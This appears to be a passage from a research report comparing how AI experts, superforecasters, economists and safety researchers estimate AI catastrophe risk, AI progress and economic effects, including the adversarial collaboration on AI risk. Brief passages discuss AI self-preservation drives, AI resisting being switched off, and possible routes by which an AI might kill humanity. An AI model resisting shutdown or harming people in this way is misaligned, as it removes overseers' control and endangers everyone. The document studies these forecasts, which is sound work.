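The gap falls from about ten decibans in the first row to eight in the second and four in the third. Assuming AGI therefore reduces the disagreement only a little, and extending the forecast by a century reduces it much more. Many superforecasters seem to think that if AI destroys humanity, it will take a long time. This evidence is weak because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered and the follow-up questions no longer included the precise definition of extinction.

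The experts were also more pessimistic about other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The gap between the two groups was largest on AI in percentage points, but not clearly in ratios. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction by nuclear war, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, which is close to the eightfold gap on AI.

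People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Knowledge of machine learning can't easily explain this pattern, since it doesn't help anyone estimate how many people would survive a nuclear war. The pattern could reflect people's general views of how fragile humanity is, or a habit of giving larger or smaller numbers for any unlikely event.

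The teams' summaries show that much of the argument was about whether AI could kill everyone. Doubters stressed the logistics, arguing that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down, and that people would defend themselves. Those more worried listed possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

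The groups disagreed much less about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But after the tournament, the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, and superforecasters gave more to nuclear risks than to AI.

### The spread inside each group

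Estimates varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most AI experts gave estimates between 0.1% and near certainty, though two gave far lower ones. The 15 generalist risk experts agreed the most, but their estimates still varied by one or two orders of magnitude.

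By a rough calculation, the eightfold gap between the medians accounts for little of this spread. The medians, 3% and 0.38%, are 0.90 apart on a base-ten logarithmic scale. If the groups are equally large and their average logarithms differ by the same amount, the variance between them is 0.45², or 0.20. If the standard deviation within each group is one order of magnitude, the gap accounts for 0.20/1.20, or 17%, of the total variance. If it is two, the share is 0.20/4.20, or 5%.

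The actual figure seems to lie between these two. Without the zeros, the middle 90% of the participants' estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, a range of 5.6 orders of magnitude. In a bell curve, the middle 90% covers about 3.3 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be 1.7 orders of magnitude and the total variance 2.9. The difference between the two groups would then account for about 7% of the variance, or about 5% with the real mix of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. On the same assumptions, a randomly chosen superforecaster would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen AI expert about one time in three.

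The calculated share could be too low. The gap between the average logarithms may be wider than the gap between the medians, because many superforecasters gave extremely small numbers that pull down their average but not their median. If the averages were 1.5 orders of magnitude apart, about 19% of the disagreement would be between groups of equal size, and the rest would still be among people in the same group.

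Disagreement within the groups was also wider for earlier dates. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, so the 200-fold gap between the medians for that year doesn't necessarily mean that differences between the groups account for a larger share of the disagreement than they do for 2100.

### Why months of argument changed so little

Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that they mostly kept their forecasts.

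Some participants blame the format. One commented on the institute's announcement that one early forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded. This person's team had about a dozen members, most of them known only by anonymous usernames. Another participant said that people were tired by the time experts and superforecasters met, and wondered whether strong team identities had made them stubborn. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions and should have concentrated on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability.

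If two people exchange a few hurried comments and neither changes their mind, they may be ignoring evidence, or they may have received very little of it. The tournament therefore shows that the gap persisted through months of contact, but it is a weak test of whether a thorough exchange of evidence would close it.

Karger and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation for the lack of movement, which they find puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. People commonly assume that others think as they do, which is an easy mistake for someone who spends most of their time among like-minded colleagues.

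Participants who were good at predicting others' answers, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. If people with this skill are also better at forecasting the distant future, the low estimates deserve more weight.

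But Hadshar points out that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with a school of thought. Also, only five AI experts scored in the top fifth.

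### What AI researchers say when someone writes to all of them

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people than the tournament did, but each respondent gives the questions much less thought. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to survey everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and whose email address they could find. Of those with working addresses, 15% (2,778 people) responded in October 2023.

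Each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
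| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The event in the second question is one way the event in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Because the organisers assigned the questions at random, a difference between schools can't explain this. Naming a specific route to disaster may have made disaster easier to imagine, as the detailed scenarios about Canada's break-up did for Tetlock's experts.

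The survey found only modest differences between groups of researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead, researchers with a first degree from Asia had a higher median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment and expected human-level AI sooner. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But the median was at least 5% among researchers who studied in the United States, in Europe and in Asia, and among those in industry and in universities. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had published at the two conferences covered by earlier surveys held very similar opinions to the full sample.

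Even a fairly large regional gap would explain little of the variation in AI researchers' estimates. With a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the total variance is 529. If half the respondents averaged ten points higher than the other half, the variance between the halves would be 5², or 25, about 5% of the total.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

The low response rate makes another kind of selection possible. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If sceptics often refuse for this reason, the survey will exaggerate the profession's concern.

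AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its risks, and that 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. A small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had refused because of their opinions.

Of every 100 people invited, 15 responded and 85 didn't. If a tenth of the non-respondents refused on principle, that would be about 8.5 people. If they would all have given an answer near zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who replied, the median for everyone invited would be the 45th percentile of the actual answers. AI Impacts says that was still 5%.

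People with a special interest in AI risk don't account for the 5% median either. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or hardly at all.

When a larger survey in 2025, with a response rate of only 4%, asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risks. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because someone can think a disaster has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and still worry more about misinformation, which they may regard as almost certain.

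### When the definition makes the difference

Two communities can look much further apart than they are when their estimates are for different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists about 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

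That is about 60 times the tournament AI experts' 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. But the Delphi study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to things such as privacy and democracy. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, so one person could consistently give both answers. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high estimates can raise, and the Delphi experts answered after three more years of AI progress.

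### People who work on AI risk

The highest estimates come from people whose job is to study or reduce the danger. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The 44 who replied included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

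Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The median was 20% for a related question about losing value through too little technical safety research. Neither question is about extinction. One respondent noted that a future far better than the present could still count as a drastic loss if an even better one had been possible.

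Respondents who worked at MIRI gave much higher estimates than the rest, while at least four people at the Future of Humanity Institute put the chance of a drastic loss from AI not doing what its deployers intended at about 10%. Staff at both organisations worked in the same small field and knew the same arguments, so the difference seems to reflect separate schools of thought within that field. But only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and people may have chosen an employer whose views they already shared.

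The range across the whole group was even wider, from 2% to 96%. That difference of 31 decibans is more than three times the gap between the tournament's two medians on extinction. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In the survey's closest comparison, 11 out of 19 did, or 58%. His overestimate is consistent with the later finding that strong believers in AI risk overestimate other people's forecasts.

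More recent answers are similar. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for those working on existential risks put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered all causes, so these figures are only upper limits on their estimates for AI alone.

Selection could produce averages like these even if joining the field changed nobody's mind. In the survey of AI researchers, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, depending on the question. Suppose only those people considered working on AI safety, and the others gave 3% on average. The potential recruits must then have averaged about 35% before joining the field to produce the overall means of 16% and 19%. A high average among safety researchers is therefore poor evidence that their workplaces made them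 worried, though this doesn't prove that selection explains the whole gap.

People who choose to attend an event can differ just as sharply from other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was between 40% and 60%. Selection may not explain all of the difference from the researchers' 5%, because the organisers had changed the wording and the answer format, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey.

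### Safety researchers, academics and engineers in one survey

Asking several professions the same questions allows a more direct comparison. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were AI safety researchers, and 8% had other roles.

Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey report gives group averages and overall standard deviations but not the share of variance that lies between groups, so the shares below are calculated from those figures. They leave out respondents in other roles.

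| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 21% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 14% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 9% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 9% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 1% |

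Weighting the three groups by size (about 10% safety researchers, 72% academics and 18% industry) gives an overall average of 3.15 for the first statement. The group averages have a variance of 0.29 around that figure. The overall standard deviation is 1.19, which makes the total variance 1.42, so differences between the groups account for 21% of the total variance.

Most of that comes from the safety researchers, because academics and people in industry gave similar answers. If the three groups were equally large, the share would rise from 21% to about 41%.

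The sample probably included only seven safety researchers, because their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh (for instance, 1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). Their average for the first statement therefore has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is too large for chance to explain easily, but the shares could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. With three groups of this total size, chance alone would produce a share of about 3%, so the 1% for self-preservation drives is not evidence of a difference between the groups.

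This last result is surprising, because self-preservation is central to many arguments for AI catastrophe. An AI that resists being switched off is more dangerous. People in the different professions gave similar answers about whether such drives will emerge but very different ones about whether humans will always be able to turn off an AI. They seem to disagree less about how advanced AI will behave than about whether humans could stop it.

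The seven or so safety researchers may also be unusually alike, because most came through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

Field concludes that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is a network of correlations. Experts who thought catastrophic risks were overstated tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals and that we could turn them off. The network includes the statements with the strongest correlations, and two statements are linked only if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25.

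Correlations like these show what Van Gunten and colleagues, writing about economists, called alignment, which doesn't require two camps. The same network would appear if concern about AI varied smoothly across the profession, with most people near the middle. To show two clusters, Field would have to test whether a model with two separate groups fits the individual answers better than one with a single continuous scale.

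## Do the same groups disagree about AI progress and its economic effects?

AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but they agree on most questions about how fast AI will improve. The best evidence is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, which covered AI's progress, its use in science and its spread through society.

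The panel had 339 experts: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. It also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers found most of the experts through citation counts, leading conferences and the staff lists of AI companies and think tanks, so an outsider could sort them by profession without seeing their forecasts.

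### Four professions with similar forecasts

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on 68 forecasts for which it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same people answered many related questions, so the extra 12 are not good evidence of real differences.

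Profession probably explains only a few per cent of the disagreement on a typical question. With about 60 people in each of two professions, a gap that accounted for 6% of the variance would be statistically significant about four times in five. If gaps of that size were common, most of the comparisons would have been significant. The groups may have been too small to reveal smaller differences.

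This contradicts the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and employees of AI companies are optimistic. But the most optimistic employees may be missing from the panel. About 18% of the people invited worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this when they calculated the experts' median forecasts, but not when they tested for differences between groups.

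The experts still disagreed with one another. A quarter of them forecast that drugs discovered with AI would account for 10% or less of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter forecast 50% or more.

On questions that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The 51% includes disagreement within professions, so it could be that high even if every profession had the same average forecast.

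### Superforecasters were only slightly more cautious

Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the forecasts. They predicted less progress on 26% and more on 4%. On average, a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. By the rough calculation used earlier, a randomly chosen AI expert in the 2022 tournament would give a higher estimate of extinction risk than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 65% of the time.

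Averaging hides some large gaps that run in opposite directions. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. A random expert gave a higher forecast than a random superforecaster about 68% of the time, so the two groups overlapped about as little on this question as on extinction. Superforecasters had the higher forecast for AI-discovered drugs, expecting them to make up 45% of sales in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

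By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected less progress overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these median forecasts:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |

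AGI here meant a commercially available system that does almost all non-physical work better than most professionals and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The two groups also gave nearly identical probabilities for how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, such as electricity and agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from that summer in which both groups expected American chatbot users to value a month's access at about $450 in 2026.

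Some of this agreement may come from the wording. The AGI question asks what other panelists will think, so two people with different views of AI could give the same answer because they expect the same vote. The panel's first survey had a similar problem, because it asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The experts' average answer was 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that this is a predicted share of panelists, not the probability of rapid progress.

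Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 70% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Their forecast of the vote for "rapid" should be 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5%, or 24.5%, rather than 30%. Questions about robotaxis and software tasks don't have this problem.

### What AI might do to the economy

People can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked about both in a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. In most results, the researchers combined the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

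Participants considered three descriptions of what AI could do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere humans can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

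Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. Participants then forecast economic outcomes both with and without assuming a particular scenario. The median forecasts of annual US economic growth, averaged over the five years up to each date, were:

| Group | 2030, no assumption | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, no assumption | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
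| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small relative to disagreement within them. In the forecasts for 2030 that assumed rapid progress, the medians for economists and AI experts were 0.4 percentage points apart, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. If both groups' forecasts follow a bell curve with that spread and the groups are equally large, profession accounts for about 3% of the variance in the combined forecasts.

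The conclusion is less certain for 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts' median forecast is 1.8 points higher than the economists', enough to make the economy about 40% larger after twenty years. If forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of two points, profession accounts for about 17% of the variance. The gap also fits the popular idea that people who work on AI expect more from it than economists do.

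The groups' forecasts were closer for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. The rate was 62.6% in early 2025. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected it to fall to 55.0% by 2050, superforecasters to 54.6% and AI experts to 54%.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Two economists might disagree about growth because one expects much faster AI progress, or because they disagree about what the same AI would do to the economy. Cunningham (2025), whom Karger and colleagues quote, favours the first explanation: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

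Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance twice, between scenarios and between forecasters. They began with each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts. A 90th percentile forecast of 5% growth, for example, means the person sees a 90% chance that growth will be 5% or less. They fitted two bell curves to each person's growth forecasts, one for growth overall and one for growth if AI progress is rapid.

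They then worked out what each person must expect if progress is not rapid. Suppose Lena, an economist, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects average growth of 3.8% if it happens and 2.6% overall. Her expectation for the other cases, x, must satisfy:

0.2 × 3.8% + 0.8 × x = 2.6%

So x is 2.3%. A similar calculation gives the variance. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of economists gave answers that implied a negative variance, which is impossible, so the researchers left those answers out.

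Next, they pooled the forecasts. This is like drawing a scenario at random according to the average probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. The more likely an economist thinks the scenario is, the greater their chance of being drawn. The law of total variance splits the variation in growth rates into a part within scenarios and a part between them, then splits each part into individual uncertainty and disagreement.

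The economists' results, in per cent of total variance, were:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 85.2 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| Individual uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

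The last two rows add up to the total variance between scenarios, which never exceeded 6.1% for any outcome, including unemployment, household income and wealth inequality. These figures compare individual forecasters rather than schools of thought. Everyone in the table is an economist, so none of the disagreement is between professions.

Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is adds little to the disagreement about growth, because economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Rapid progress would raise their expected growth in 2030 by only about one percentage point, so that gap changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress differed by far more.

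However, the method puts some disagreement about AI in the wrong category. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, even though economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress. The middle half of their answers ranged from 16.8% to 60%. The median growth forecasts for these two scenarios differ by 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation this disagreement accounts for less than 2% of the total variance in growth for 2030. Moving it to the other category would leave most of the 16.1% in place.

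Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people could imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario. They think this had a limited effect because participants who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The 2050 results are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. If two economists both assume rapid progress by 2030 but disagree about how AI will develop over the following twenty years, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics. The results are therefore stronger evidence against Cunningham's view for 2030 than for 2050.

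It also applies only to the kinds of people Karger and colleagues surveyed. Some technologists and economists have discussed growth of around 30% a year, far above any group's median, and Karger and colleagues note that their sample may not include people with the most extreme expectations of AI. Cunningham could be right about the dispute between those people and most economists, even if economists disagree with one another mainly about the economy.

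### Did the panel ask about catastrophe?

The panel's first three surveys did not ask about catastrophe, but in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, one of its researchers said later surveys would include some risk questions. The ninth, in May and June 2026, defined catastrophe almost exactly as the 2022 tournament did, with more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe:

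| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two groups that agreed about the risk in each scenario could therefore still disagree about the overall risk by 2100 if one was certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress. Their disagreement could be almost as large as the one between the tournament's AI experts (12%) and superforecasters (2%).

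But no group in the economic study was close to certain about how fast AI would progress. Suppose everyone thinks the risk is 2% if progress is slow, 5% if it is moderate and 10% if it is rapid. The economists' average scenario probabilities would then imply a total risk of 4.5%, and the superforecasters' would imply 4.3%. Differences this small in expected progress can't produce a sixfold gap in estimates of catastrophic risk. This fits the tournament's follow-up survey, in which assuming AGI would exist by 2070 only slightly reduced the gap in extinction estimates.

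The institute's account of the ninth survey gives no median for superforecasters on catastrophe, so the published results don't show whether the groups still disagree about catastrophe when they assume the same AI progress.

### Why catastrophe might divide the groups more

In the ninth survey, superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters and 62% among experts, which suggests that superforecasters aren't generally less willing to predict harm. The groups seem to disagree mainly about harm on a far larger scale, which fits the tournament's arguments over whether AI could kill everyone.

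The two studies also recruited different experts. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, whereas the panel's were chosen mainly for professional prominence. The panel's experts might therefore be less worried about AI and closer to superforecasters in general outlook.

Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their expert respondents had ties to effective altruism or focused their work on AI safety or existential risk, compared with 14% of the experts they invited. When they reweighted the sample to reduce this group's share to 12% and made other adjustments, the experts' median forecasts barely changed.

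This is weak evidence that people with such ties have the same expectations of AI progress as everyone else. If they differed from other experts by half a standard deviation, lowering their share by 16 percentage points would move the average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which the other adjustments could easily hide. Half a standard deviation is about the size of the tournament's gap over extinction. A better test would compare the two kinds of experts directly, on both progress and catastrophe.

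Most of the panel's questions concern the next few years, while many of the tournament's looked ahead to 2100. Longer horizons seem to increase disagreement about the economy. For example, economists and AI experts differ more about growth under rapid AI progress when they forecast further ahead. But the tournament's ratios followed the opposite pattern, and the ratio for extinction was largest for 2030. The panel's experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for AGI, even though they could choose any year up to 2100. The panel's shorter horizon therefore can't explain the agreement by itself.

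Better data may also help explain why the groups disagree less about AI progress and its economic effects than about catastrophe. The researchers showed participants past figures for many outcomes, such as growth and the use of AI at work, so people from different schools could start from similar numbers. No comparable data exist for a catastrophe caused by AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that their participants may even have relied too heavily on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

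The growth forecasts partly support the idea that groups agree more when they have past data to guide them. For 2050, the four groups' median forecasts ranged from 2.5% to 3.0% when participants made no assumption about AI, but from 3.5% to 5.3% when they assumed rapid progress, a scenario unlike anything in the data. The AGI forecasts fit this explanation less well, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers without any history of AGI to guide them.

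## Has adversarial collaboration narrowed the gap over AI risk?

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design research together to work out why. They show that they can describe each other's position fairly and agree in advance which observations would move them closer. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term and proposed the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical articles and replies. A survey can show that two groups disagree more about catastrophe than about AI progress, but it can't make them work out the reason.

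The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the group concerned about AI risk and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the skeptical group.

### The method's record in other disputes

Kahneman took part in one of the best-known adversarial collaborations. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising once income reached about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and in 2023 they jointly reported that happiness levels off only among an unhappy minority and keeps rising with income for most people. Agreement was easier because the data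 already existed and each side was partly right.

Tests of theories of consciousness have been less conclusive. In 2025, a consortium that included supporters of two leading theories published results from brain recordings of 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, explains why joint tests can fail to settle a dispute. Researchers need experiments for which every theory makes a prediction. Some theories can make one only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction and lose little if it fails. The search for a shared test can also lead researchers to test something peripheral to the theories.

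Political psychologists used the method to study whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are more reluctant to change their minds. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, began with 44 ways of measuring mental rigidity and discarded every one that any adversary thought flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence about it. The adversaries then chose political statements balanced between left and right. A moderator who had not led research for any camp analysed the data.

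Across two studies of 6,181 Americans, conservatives were on average more rigid than liberals, and people with extreme views were usually more rigid than moderates, but both effects were tiny. A randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. All the adversaries signed the conclusion that strong general claims about ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted. But they had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, so nobody was obliged to concede.

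Simple changes of mind seem to be uncommon in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in these projects whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Some said the work had shown when each side's theory held. One objected that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!" Tetlock advocates the method and co-wrote this survey, the study of rigidity and the report on the AI project.

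### Choosing people because they disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited the two groups for the AI project. For the skeptical group, they chose 11 people who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, they looked for 11 people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested candidates. The researchers then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

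A collapse short of extinction also counted as an existential catastrophe if it began before 2100 and kept the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The researchers chose participants based on their forecasts, so the project was better suited to explaining the gap than to measuring it.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The design therefore gave the skeptics more exposure to the case for concern than the concerned group got to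 the case against it.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions became combative.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. All but one would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These answers, together with their overall estimate of the risk, imply how likely they thought a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

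### Who changed their minds

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In log-odds, it shrank by only 8%, from 25.2 to 23.2 decibans. The project's debates may not have caused even this much movement.

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which had grown quickly after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. This person had the group's median estimate both before and after, so the group's median fell only because of one participant's reaction to outside events. Another of the three also mentioned thinking more deeply about regulation, so the project may have helped in that case.

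A participant who went from 65% to 55% did credit the project's discussions, but now gave a 10% chance to AI taking control without causing extinction, which is also a worrying outcome. Another had learned that the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared was a less bleak precedent than it had seemed, and the sixth gave no reason.

Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One skeptic who raised the estimate had started at one in 100 million. During a call, this skeptic guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the estimate, almost certainly upwards, then realised that it must already be too low and multiplied it by ten. The reasoning is sound, because a coherent forecast equals the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later.

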